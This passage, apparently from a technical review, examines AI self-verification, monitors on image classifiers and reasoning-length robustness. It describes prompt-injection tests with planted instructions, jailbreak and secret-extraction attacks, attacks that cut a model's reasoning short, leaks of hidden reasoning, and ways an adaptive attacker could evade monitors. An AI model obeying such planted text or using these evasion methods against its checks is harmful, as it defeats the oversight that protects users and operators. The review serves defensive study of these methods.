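Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual questions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving it, but to check a fact, a model needs the same knowledge it needed to state the fact.

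Jin and colleagues used the same model to answer and to check, but tried to make checking a different task. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, and any disagreement is turned into a narrow question about the image. The model answers that question in a fresh run, without seeing either earlier answer, and the system keeps the original answer only if the new observation supports it. The average false-accept rate fell to about 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from about 56% to 61%. That is still weak, because a check that rejected everything would score 50%.

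### What the 64.5% blind spot measures

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to fix their own errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He placed the same error in one of two positions. In one, it appeared as part of the model's own unfinished answer. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. If the model fixed the error only in the second position, it had the knowledge but had not applied it to its own text. He defines the blind spot as

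1 − (share fixed in the model's own text) / (share fixed in the user's text)

A model that fixes 60% of the errors in the user's text but only 21% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower on its own text. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. The errors ranged from sums that were off by one to faulty steps in longer solutions. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

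This number is the relative gap between two success rates in tests where Tsui inserted the errors. Han incorrectly cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. It also differs from the blind spot in Han's model, which is a class of errors that the check always passes.

The effect was smaller for errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models fixed 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to fix at least that share. The remaining 89% or more may reflect missing knowledge, in which case presenting the answer as someone else's would not help.

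### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

A more capable model makes fewer errors, but a check may catch a smaller share of them. When Zhou and colleagues used the model Qwen2.5-72B to check mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers found the same trend with nearly all their checking models, though similarities between the two Qwen models, which the same company makes, could explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

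Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, a preprint from the company AltSlate Labs, varied the size of the answering model within one family. The checking model, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion version. The three largest models were too close together to rank. (The paper calls this figure the "blind-spot rate", but it is what this report calls the average false-accept rate.)

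Stronger checking models caught more errors, but at least one also rejected correct answers. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while two stronger checking models accepted only 5–9%. However, one of the two, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly one right answer in seven.

A false-accept rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor. The models that made the errors in these studies were mostly small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026, so testers can't apply the figures to a current system.

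### Self-correction before and after training

Self-correction adds a step to self-verification in which the model revises its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes became less accurate when they tried.

When Jin and colleagues let their medical models check and revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, and 67% to 96% of those answers ended up wrong but accepted. Using MirageCheck as the check prevented the decline, but final accuracy was still only 41.3%.

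Training has reduced the blind spot in language models. Tsui found that ordinary training examples almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it, while examples written by reasoning models constantly do. He trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics problems, the original model could have fixed at most 2.9% of the errors placed in its own text, and the retrained one fixed 36.3%. In two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning examples, the blind spot shrank by an average of 84.1%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot by this measure.

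But a model that corrects itself while answering may gain little from checking itself again afterwards. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, and Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already done the useful checking. Han's selection effect would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it here. Self-correction would remove the errors that the model can recognise, so the errors left in its final answers would mostly be ones that it can't. A later section covers whether long reasoning also protects against attacks.

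### How to measure the correlation

Han proposes a procedure that needs only the check's verdicts and an answer key. With additions from the other studies, it runs as follows:

1. **Collect the model's own wrong answers**, on tasks with known solutions. Errors from another model, or errors that the tester invented, may have quite different false-accept rates.
2. **Hide the answer key from the check.** The key should only decide which answers were wrong.
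3. **Run the check at least twice on each wrong answer**, in fresh sessions and with the randomness setting used in deployment.
4. **Estimate the average false-accept rate and the correlation.**
5. **Do the same with right answers**, to find out whether the check keeps rejecting the same ones.
6. **Repeat with a different kind of check**, such as a model from another family or an outside tool.

The second step matters because a system's errors may not appear in its own records. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that a checking model had rejected. The checking model consistently marked about 3% of the delivered answers wrong, but according to the answer key, between 14% and 32% were wrong. This was a single training run, but the gap is far too large for chance to explain easily.

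For the fourth step, let m₁ be the share of all verdicts that accept a wrong answer, and m₂ the share of wrong answers that the check accepts both times. The estimate is

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ · (1 − m₁))

Suppose a tester runs the check twice on each of 200 wrong answers, and it accepts 31 of them twice, 58 once and 111 never. Then m₁ is 0.30 and m₂ is 0.155, so the correlation is about 0.31. If the verdicts were independent, the check would have accepted only about 18 answers twice. With 200 answers the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.17 to 0.45, but it excludes zero, which is enough to rule out the independence formula.

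Two runs can't reveal the shape of the distribution and provide little information about a blind spot. Han simulated one check that always passed a tenth of the errors and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%. The two checks could hardly be told apart with five runs per error, but they could with fifty. A tester who wants to predict the effect of ten checks should therefore fit the model to a few runs, predict the result, and then run ten checks on a new set of errors.

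Some checks, including many detectors and layer monitors for images, always give the same verdict on the same input. The estimated correlation is then exactly 1, which correctly shows that repeating the check is useless. It doesn't show how much a different check would add. For that, the tester runs checks A and B on the same wrong answers and computes

ρ_AB = (P_both − P_A · P_B) / √(P_A · (1 − P_A) · P_B · (1 − P_B))

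P_A and P_B are the shares of wrong answers that each check passes, and P_both is the share that both pass. Suppose a check from another family also passes 30% of the 200 wrong answers above, but only 22 of them pass both checks. The correlation is then about 0.1. Running the first check twice would have left 31 errors, so running each check once is better, provided that the second check doesn't reject more right answers.

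A checker from a different model family may still share the model's mistakes. Han cites a 2026 result by Guneet Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An outside tool may differ more from the model. A calculator can recompute a sum and a test suite can run a program, and neither uses a language model to judge the result. But such tools check only what someone has specified, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

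If the claim is about attacks, the tester should repeat the measurement on wrong answers produced by an adaptive attack, using fresh runs as when measuring outcome consistency. They should report the full spread of false-accept rates across answers as well as the average, because an attacker needs only a few wrong answers that pass nearly every time.

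## Results for checks added to image classifiers

Researchers have added four main kinds of check to image classifiers, based on the classifier's own layers, further predictions by the same network, separate networks joined by logical rules, and mathematical bounds. They measured most of the gains from the first two kinds on ordinary images or under attacks that were not designed to evade the check. A valid bound holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system, but only for a stated set of changes.

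### Monitors on internal layers

SelfChecker, the monitor introduced in the first section, has to work out which class each layer's activations suggest. Xiao and colleagues do this by fitting a smooth density to the activations of the training images, separately for each layer and class:

f(v) = (1 / (m·h)) · Σ K((v − vᵢ) / h)

Here v₁ to v_m are the activations of m training images, K is a bell-shaped curve and h sets its width. The density is high where many training images of a class lie close together. For each layer, SelfChecker picks the class whose density is highest for the new image. In one example, the classifier labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the classes picked for its three main layers were 1, 6 and 6. Only one of the three matched the final label, so SelfChecker raised an alarm.

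Some layers are misleading, so the researchers tried every combination of layers for each predicted class and kept the one that gave the best alarms on validation images. On pictures of clothing, the selected layers caught 50.7% of one network's errors, compared with 33.4% for all the layers together. A second rule compares the alarm with the replacement label that SelfChecker would suggest. With another network on the same pictures, this rule reduced false alarms from 323 to 91, while correct alarms fell only from 402 to 376.

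SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions, but the rate varied widely. It caught 41.6% of a small network's errors on images of clothing and 84.2% of a larger network's errors on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. It was much worse at correcting errors than at detecting them. Using its suggested labels raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on the ten-class datasets and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100.

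Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer cars. It caught 99.0% and 93.4% of the abnormal steering predictions, with false-alarm rates of 9.4% and 4.6%. But abnormal predictions were rare, and judging from the reported scores, only about a third of the alarms were correct for one network and about a quarter for the other.

None of these tests involved an attacker, though the researchers wrote that they planned to consider adversarial inputs later. They did so in 2022 with SelfChecker++. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, describes it as "making the model immune to adversarial attacks".

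SelfChecker++ raises alarms in the same way, but then gives the classifier a substitute for the suspicious image. The substitute is the closest match it finds among images from a generator, a network trained to produce images like those in the training set. The generator is meant to reproduce the general shape of a digit but not the attacker's small alterations.

The researchers tested the monitor on images from four attack methods. It flagged an average of 70.09% of the images they counted as adversarial and wrongly flagged 4.05% of the others. The table shows the detection rates for two of the attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack from the first section, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps.

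| Images | Flagged, FGSM | Flagged, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64.4% | 39.8% |
| Clothing | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.9% | 76.5% |

On all three datasets, the monitor detected less against PGD than against the other attack, although neither attack was designed to evade it. It missed three in five of PGD's adversarial digits. SelfChecker++ only replaces images that set off an alarm, so its generator couldn't help with the digits the monitor missed.

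The detection rates also cover unaltered test images that the classifier got wrong, because the researchers counted these as adversarial. The results for corrected labels are harder to interpret. Average accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked images rose from 48.68% to 69.57%. But in the PGD test on digits, the classifier alone was right 53.05% of the time. If the monitor flagged 39.8% of the errors and the generator corrected all of those, accuracy would reach only about 72%. The paper reports 89.20%, so the detection and accuracy figures can't both describe the same set of images.

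The stated threat model is an attacker who fools the classifier without changing what a person sees in the image. It doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the monitor, and the paper reports no adaptive attack. One would probably work, because monitors of this kind are exposed to the activation-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues used against other defences. The generator step also follows Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues had partially defeated in 2018.

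### What the replication found

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the original SelfChecker results. They could check only one of the original classifiers, a small network for CIFAR-10, because Xiao and colleagues had not released the others. On that network, SelfChecker raised alarms on 63.99% of wrong predictions and 2.97% of correct ones, close to the original 61.89% and 2.04%.

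SelfChecker crashed on tabular data about bank customers, loans, house prices and medical records until Pinconschi and colleagues changed its density calculation. The results after that change are hard to use because the study's error counts conflict. For one bank-customer network, the study lists 202 wrong predictions in its description of the network but 538 in its evaluation of SelfChecker.

SelfChecker also needed more computing resources than the other two monitors in the study. Preparing it for the CIFAR-10 network took 32 minutes and used about 40 gigabytes of memory, while preparing the others took one and two minutes.

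Any monitor that learns from a classifier's mistakes can have too few to learn from. Prophecy, one of the rival monitors, derives rules from the activations that accompany right and wrong predictions. The CIFAR-10 network made few mistakes on its training images, so Prophecy caught only 4.9% of the errors on new images. After the researchers balanced the right and wrong examples, it caught 74.0% of the errors but also flagged 17.9% of correct predictions.

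The replication concerned ordinary errors and leaves open how any of the three monitors would do under attack.

### Class labels that must match concept labels

An agreement check compares several predictions about the same image. Nanda, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier to output a class and a list of concepts (*Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels*). For example, a panda should come with "animal", "paws" and "spots", and a bus with "tires", "seats" and "engine". If the network outputs "panda" with "seats" and "engine", the system rejects the prediction. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) develops the same idea.

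Nobody had to label the concepts by hand. The researchers took the 20 or 60 most relevant concepts for each CIFAR-10 class from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Training then minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_concepts

A higher α gives more weight to the class. The main tests accepted a prediction only if every concept matched the class.

The system's accepted predictions were more accurate than those of an ordinary classifier, which classified 88.12% of all test images correctly. Using 60 concepts per class instead of 20 made the accepted predictions more accurate but led to more rejections. Because the system can reject predictions, a fairer comparison would remove the ordinary classifier's least confident predictions until both kept the same share of images.

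Under FGSM, the check rejected more than 95% of the attacked images and accepted the large majority of the originals. Nanda and colleagues suggest that an attacker would find it much harder to change the class and several concepts together. The FGSM result is weak evidence for this, because FGSM takes only one gradient step and is a weak attack.

The design also lets an attacker change the class and concept outputs together, because both are computed from the same last hidden layer. If an attacker can make that layer's activations for a panda picture match those for a real bus, the network must output the same class and concepts as it does for the bus, however many concepts there are. Every bus also had the same concept labels in training, whether or not its seats were visible, so the concepts largely repeat the class and provide little independent evidence.

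### Two out of Three

Lee and Vijayan (2025), in *Two out of Three (ToT)*, compare three predictions and abstain when they disagree too much. All three use the same classifier in different ways:

1. The classifier labels the whole image.
2. A separate vision model looks for the kind of object that the classifier named, such as a dog. The classifier then labels a crop of that region, usually after blurring.
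3. The system divides the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer into a three-by-three grid, matches each part to one of 1,000 clusters found in training images, and works out which two classes these clusters most often accompany.

If the first two predictions agree, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it checks the two classes from step 3, starting with the likelier one, and returns the first that matches either earlier prediction. If neither matches, it abstains.

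Lee and Vijayan tested five networks on 5,500 ImageNet validation images. They attacked each network with PGD and with AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 of its range (about 8/255). With moderate blurring, the first two predictions disagreed on more than 80% of the attacked images. With stronger blurring, when the system gave a final answer on an attacked image, it was right 60–90% of the time, depending on the network.

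Much of the check's benefit comes from the blur, which smooths out the fine pixel patterns that the attacks depend on. Without it, the classifier often repeated its mistake on the crop. The previous section explains how to measure this kind of shared error.

Blurring also makes the check less reliable on clean pictures. Without blur, the first two predictions disagreed on about 6% of them, and this share rose with the amount of blur. The 6% and the 80% therefore come from different settings, and quoting them together would make the check look better than it is.

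The researchers created the attacked pictures in advance, using only the base classifiers, and reported no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the check could search for changes that mislead the classifier on both the sharp picture and a blurred crop. Gaussian blur is differentiable, so gradients pass through it easily. Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing in a similar way. The published results don't show how much of the 80% would remain under such an attack.

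### Logical rules over several predictors

Rules can combine predictions from separately trained networks, so the check doesn't have to rely on one network's features. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) use road signs as their example. A main network classifies the sign, while weaker auxiliary networks recognise properties such as its shape and contents. Each rule links a label to a property that is either sufficient for it (a sign that reads "STOP" is a stop sign) or necessary for it (a stop sign must be an octagon).

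The rules are weighted, so one mistaken auxiliary network doesn't automatically overrule the others. Suppose the only possible labels are "stop" and "speed limit". The main network's vote has a weight of 2, and the shape and text networks' votes have weights of 1.5 each. An attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, and the main network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The shape network still detects an octagon and the text network still reads "STOP", so the vote is 3 to 2 for "stop". The attacker has to fool at least two of the three networks with one set of stickers to change the result.

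The benefit depends on whether the networks fail together. Suppose the stickers fool the main network 80% of the time and each auxiliary network 20% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attacker fools at least two networks with probability

0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.296

The rules cut the attack success rate from 80% to about 30%. But if the shape network relies on the same features as the main network and fails whenever the main network does, the stickers succeed at least 80% of the time and the rule about octagons gives no protection. Training the networks separately makes this overlap less likely but, as explained in the first section, doesn't rule it out.

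An attacker can also choose a target that breaks no rule. Many speed limit signs have the same shape and border and differ only in the number. The shape network can't distinguish a limit of 30 from a limit of 80, so an attacker who wants to change one into the other has fewer networks to fool.

Gürel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their pipeline is more robust than the main network alone. They also report that it resisted physical alterations, limited pixel changes and natural corruption better than adversarial training did, under both white-box and black-box attacks. To check whether such a gain survives an adaptive attack, a tester has to attack all the networks together and target the final label. Attacking each network separately could miss an image that fools two of them at once.

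*CARE*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), also combines several networks with logical rules, but it mainly reports *certified accuracy*, the share of images for which a proof shows that the system keeps the right label under every change up to a stated size. Applying the rules exactly can be slow because it involves a huge number of combinations of predictions, so CARE trains another network to approximate the calculation.

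The reported certified accuracy is much higher than that of earlier methods. Shared features can't invalidate a proof that covers the whole pipeline, though they can reduce the number of images for which a proof succeeds.

### Verifiers that prove a bound

Unlike a detector, which estimates whether something has gone wrong, a verifier tries to prove that no change within a stated set can cause an error. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) introduced *predictor-verifier training*, which trains two networks together. The predictor labels images, and the verifier helps calculate a limit on how far any permitted change could favour a wrong label. Training reduces a weighted sum of the predictor's ordinary error and this limit.

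A small example shows why the verifier doesn't itself have to be trustworthy. Let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one, so the label is safe if the margin stays above zero. Suppose an attacker can set one input x to any value from −1 to 1, and

margin = 0.4 + a − b, where a = max(0, x + 1) and b = max(0, x)

The lowest possible margin is 0.4, when x is −1, so this label is safe. Here anyone can check every case, but a real network has far too many. A quick alternative is to treat a and b as if they varied independently. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, the worst combination gives 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6. This lower limit is valid but too loose to prove the label safe, because a can't be 0 when b is 1.

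The verifier supplies a number, λ, that restores some of the connection between a and b. The new limit is the lowest value, over all x, a and b in their ranges, of

0.4 + a − b + λ · (max(0, x + 1) − a) − λ · (max(0, x) − b)

For every combination that can really occur, the two terms with λ are zero and the expression equals the true margin. The lowest value over all combinations, including the impossible ones, therefore can't be higher than the true lowest margin. This is so for any λ:

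| λ | Limit on the lowest margin | Does it prove the label safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | No |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | Yes |

A badly trained verifier may miss some proofs, but the ones it finds are still valid. An attacker who fools the verifier network can therefore only weaken the limit it proves, whereas an attacker who fools a detector gets a wrong answer accepted.

Dvijotham and colleagues reported better verified robustness than earlier methods on small datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. They also trained what they believed to be the first verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10. Later in 2018, several of the same researchers found that the separate verifier was often unnecessary. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained networks with the quick method (λ = 0 in the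 example). The limit this method computes is loose for an ordinary network, but training can make it tight enough.

### What a proof covers

A typical proof concerns one image and a set of changes to it, such as every way of altering each pixel by at most 4/255. It covers all attacks within that set, including ones that nobody has invented. It doesn't cover attacks that change any pixel by more than the limit, as a rotation or sticker can.

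A proof that small changes to an image won't change its label doesn't show that the label is right. Suppose a deployed system proves that every image within 4/255 of the one it received would get the same label. If an attacker made that image by changing an original by at most 4/255, the original would get the same label, so the attack hasn't changed it. But the classifier may have mislabelled the original too. Testers can detect this error by checking the correct labels, which the operator of a deployed system doesn't have.

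An attacker who isn't bound by the limit can move the image well beyond 4/255, until it and all its neighbours get the wrong label. The system can then correctly prove that the wrong label is stable. So a certificate should raise an operator's confidence in an answer only if the assumed limit on the attacker is realistic.

Classifiers with proven robustness are usually less accurate, or their proofs cover only smaller changes to the image. The certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a proven accuracy of only 39% for changes of up to 4/255. This is a guaranteed minimum on the test images, so it isn't directly comparable with the higher accuracies that other classifiers achieve against particular attacks.

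### Results by design

In the table, "proof" means that the result holds against an adaptive attacker within the stated limit, without further testing.

| Design | Reported gain | Threat model | Did the gain survive an adaptive test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | Alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones | None; ordinary test images | Not tested |
| SelfChecker++ | Alarms on 70.09% of images counted as adversarial | Attacks that fool the classifier, with no stated knowledge of the monitor | No adaptive test reported |
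| Concept labels | Rejection of over 95% of attacked images | One-step gradient attack | Not shown by this result |
| Two out of Three | Disagreement on over 80% of attacked images with moderate blur | PGD and AutoAttack on the classifier alone, about 8/255 per pixel | No adaptive test reported |
| Knowledge-enhanced pipeline | Better resistance than adversarial training on road signs | Physical changes, limited pixel changes and corruption; white-box and black-box | Unsettled without a joint attack on all the networks |
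| CARE | Higher certified accuracy than earlier methods | Any change up to a stated size | Proof, within that size |
| Predictor-verifier training | Verified robustness on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | Any change in a stated set | Proof, within that set |

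## Results for longer reasoning in language and vision-language models

Language models that reason in text before they answer resist some attacks better when they reason for longer. The gains are clearest when the prompt states a simple rule. They are small or absent when people disagree about what counts as breaking the rule, or when an attack on an image has already corrupted the visual information the model reasons from.

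Most of this evidence comes from experiments that vary the amount of reasoning in a model already trained to reason, which tests whether more inference-time compute helps. Testing whether the training itself made the model more robust requires comparing it with a similar model that didn't receive that training.

### More reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

Zaremba and colleagues asked o1-preview and o1-mini for different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded at each level. Many of their tests used arithmetic and competition mathematics. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model output 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

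The first attack was static and filled the block with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The fall wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, success first rose with extra reasoning. The researchers think this happened because a model that reasons very little can't carry out the attacker's instruction either. A tester who compared only the two lowest reasoning settings could therefore have concluded that reasoning makes the model less safe.

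The second attack was adaptive and used the automated attacker described in the first section. It also succeeded less often as the defending model reasoned more, but part of this trend may come from how reasoning was measured. The plots show the model's reasoning over a whole series of attempts, and a series ends at the first success. If they show total reasoning, an attack that succeeds immediately appears at the low end of the scale, however long the model reasoned about that attempt. The static attack's plots don't have this problem.

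In the third attack, the researchers used gradients to optimise the numerical vectors that the model reads in place of words. This requires white-box access, which ordinary users don't have. More reasoning helped against the attack in nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough of these vectors still often succeeded, even at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

More reasoning also helped in the website test from the first section, where planted instructions told the model to output "COMPROMISED". Attack success fell to zero in most settings. The pattern was similar when the model read several web results and the last one contained the attack.

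These experiments vary compute within one model, so they avoid comparing different base models. But they don't include the equal-compute control described earlier, a vote over several short answers, which might produce some of the same gain.

### Clear rules and disputed ones

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
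2. Rules exist that define what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. It knows those rules.
4. It can apply them to the case in front of it, even if the case is unlike its training data.

Their evidence concerns only the fourth condition. The arithmetic prompts largely met the others by marking the untrusted text and telling the model to ignore it. An email assistant may have to work out which sentences are instructions from its user, and if it gets that wrong, more time to apply a rule helps little.

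The arithmetic tests were also unambiguous, since a program could check whether the model had output 42. Responses to requests for harmful information are harder to judge. The researchers gave their automated attacker a list of forbidden requests and let it rephrase them freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, and the researchers found little evidence that more reasoning helped the model resist.

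They attribute this result to the grading. Much of the requested information has both harmless and harmful uses, and the attacker typically began by removing any sign of bad intent. OpenAI's rules might then allow the model to answer the reworded question, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as a success for the attacker. A high attack success rate on this test therefore mixes real violations with permitted answers, and the published figures don't separate them.

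Longer reasoning can still show a benefit when the rules are ambiguous. The researchers also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 forbidden requests and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The jailbreaks were fixed, whereas the automated attacker could keep changing the request until the rule no longer clearly applied.

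Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. Human judges decided whether an answer broke OpenAI's rules. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried these prompts on the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
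| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacks took about twice as much effort at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. This is a useful gain, but the attack success rate was still far above zero. With 20 successes per level, the averages are too imprecise to rank the middle three levels. The success rate of transferred prompts barely changed after level 3.

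### When a model reasons too little or too much

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to shorten that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack designed to make models think less. It was often more effective than the ordinary static attack on o1-mini, and less so on o1-preview. An operator can monitor for such attacks because unusually short reasoning is easy to measure.

Unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, the attack succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model reasoned longest than on inputs with a typical amount of reasoning. The researchers suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to provoke.

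This is consistent with the main result that raising the requested reasoning level lowers the average attack success rate. Within a level, a difficult or hostile input may cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so an operator shouldn't treat the length of one response's reasoning as evidence that the response is safe.

### The same test on open models

OpenAI doesn't release o1's weights, so outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. They controlled the length of reasoning with a token budget. When a model reached the budget, the software cut off its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If the model began to finish early, the software prompted it to continue.

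The researchers used three tests. In the first, a prompt injection test, a document contained an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. In the second, an attacker tried to extract a secret key from the model's instructions. In the third, a user made harmful requests and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the model refused.

| Test | Model | Resistance at 100 tokens | Resistance at 16,000 tokens |
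|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Secret extraction | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The first two results extend the o1 finding to smaller models, and the third shows the same weakness. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help, but the difference may also depend on whether the prompt states the rules. They credit the improvement in the first two tests to explicit rules in the prompt, such as an instruction not to follow commands in the document. The harmful-request test instead measures rules that a model learned in training. The tests with clear rules were therefore also the ones that stated them in the prompt. An experiment that stated the rules for harmful requests in the prompt could help separate the two effects.

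In the injection test, a model trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning may behave oddly if the software stops it after 100, so part of the rise from 35% to 75% could be recovery from that interruption. The score measures how often the model ignored the planted instruction, so a model that produced nonsense would also score well. Reporting how well the model did its main task at each budget would show how much this matters.

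### Counting what appears in the reasoning

All these results are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning text, counting any forbidden material in it as a failure, whatever the final answer was. The trend reversed, with scores falling as reasoning grew longer. For a 14-billion-parameter R1 model, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60 percentage points. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

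The researchers call this an inverse scaling law and explain it with a short argument. Let E_L be the event that a forbidden word or string appears somewhere in the first L tokens of reasoning. A text that contains the string after L tokens still contains it after L + 1, so

P(E_L) ≤ P(E_{L+1})

If every new token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then

P(E_L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

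The right-hand side approaches 1 as the text grows.

The first inequality is true of any growing text, including one typed at random. It applies closely here because the software makes a long piece of reasoning by continuing a short one. Resistance on this measure could stay level or fall as the budget grew, but apart from sampling noise it couldn't rise. The direction of the trend is therefore no evidence that longer reasoning makes a model worse at following rules. (The inequality need not hold between o1's settings, because a model asked for more effort may reason differently from the first word.)

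The second formula needs the stronger assumption that the risk never drops below p. The reported figures allow a rough test. If 10% of the texts fail within 100 tokens and the risk per token stays constant, the share that survive 16,000 tokens is 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about one in 20 million. The reported share is below 20%, but if it is close to 20%, the average risk per token after the first 100 was only about a tenth of the initial risk.

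Such a drop could occur because a model settles on the right rule early and then sticks to it. It may also occur because the prompts differ in difficulty, so the hard ones fail early and leave mostly easy ones, as in Han's analysis of repeated checks. A tester can measure the change directly by taking the texts that are still clean at each point and counting how many fail in the next 1,000 tokens.

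The danger can be real even though the direction of the trend follows from the measure. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret key that appears there has leaked, and longer reasoning gives the key more chances to appear. Harmful instructions in visible reasoning are a similar problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is different, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. A forbidden phrase in the reasoning does little harm if it doesn't affect the answer.

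Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. In a competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants exposed the hidden reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model may also be able to use tools while it reasons, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Wu and colleagues simulated tool use by letting models write tool calls in their reasoning. One Phi model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This measure can't improve as the text grows either, but here each failure could be a harmful action. The models had no real tools, so the 87% figure is only a rough guide to deployed agents.

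### Reasoning about a corrupted picture

Extra reasoning helped much less against altered images. On Attack-Bard, a set of images altered to mislead Google's Bard, attacks on a version of o1 that reads images succeeded 46% of the time. At the highest level of reasoning shown, they succeeded 39% of the time.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning adds robustness only when the attacked input is close enough to the training data for the model to make sense of it. A vision-language model passes a picture through an image encoder, which turns the pixels into features that the language model can use. If the attack corrupts those features, the language model reasons from incorrect information about the picture.

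In one experiment, several vision-language models described attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had to name the object from the descriptions alone. One of them, LLaVA-v1.5, described a water bird as a person swimming. Across the whole set, Claude did no better with more reasoning when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions.

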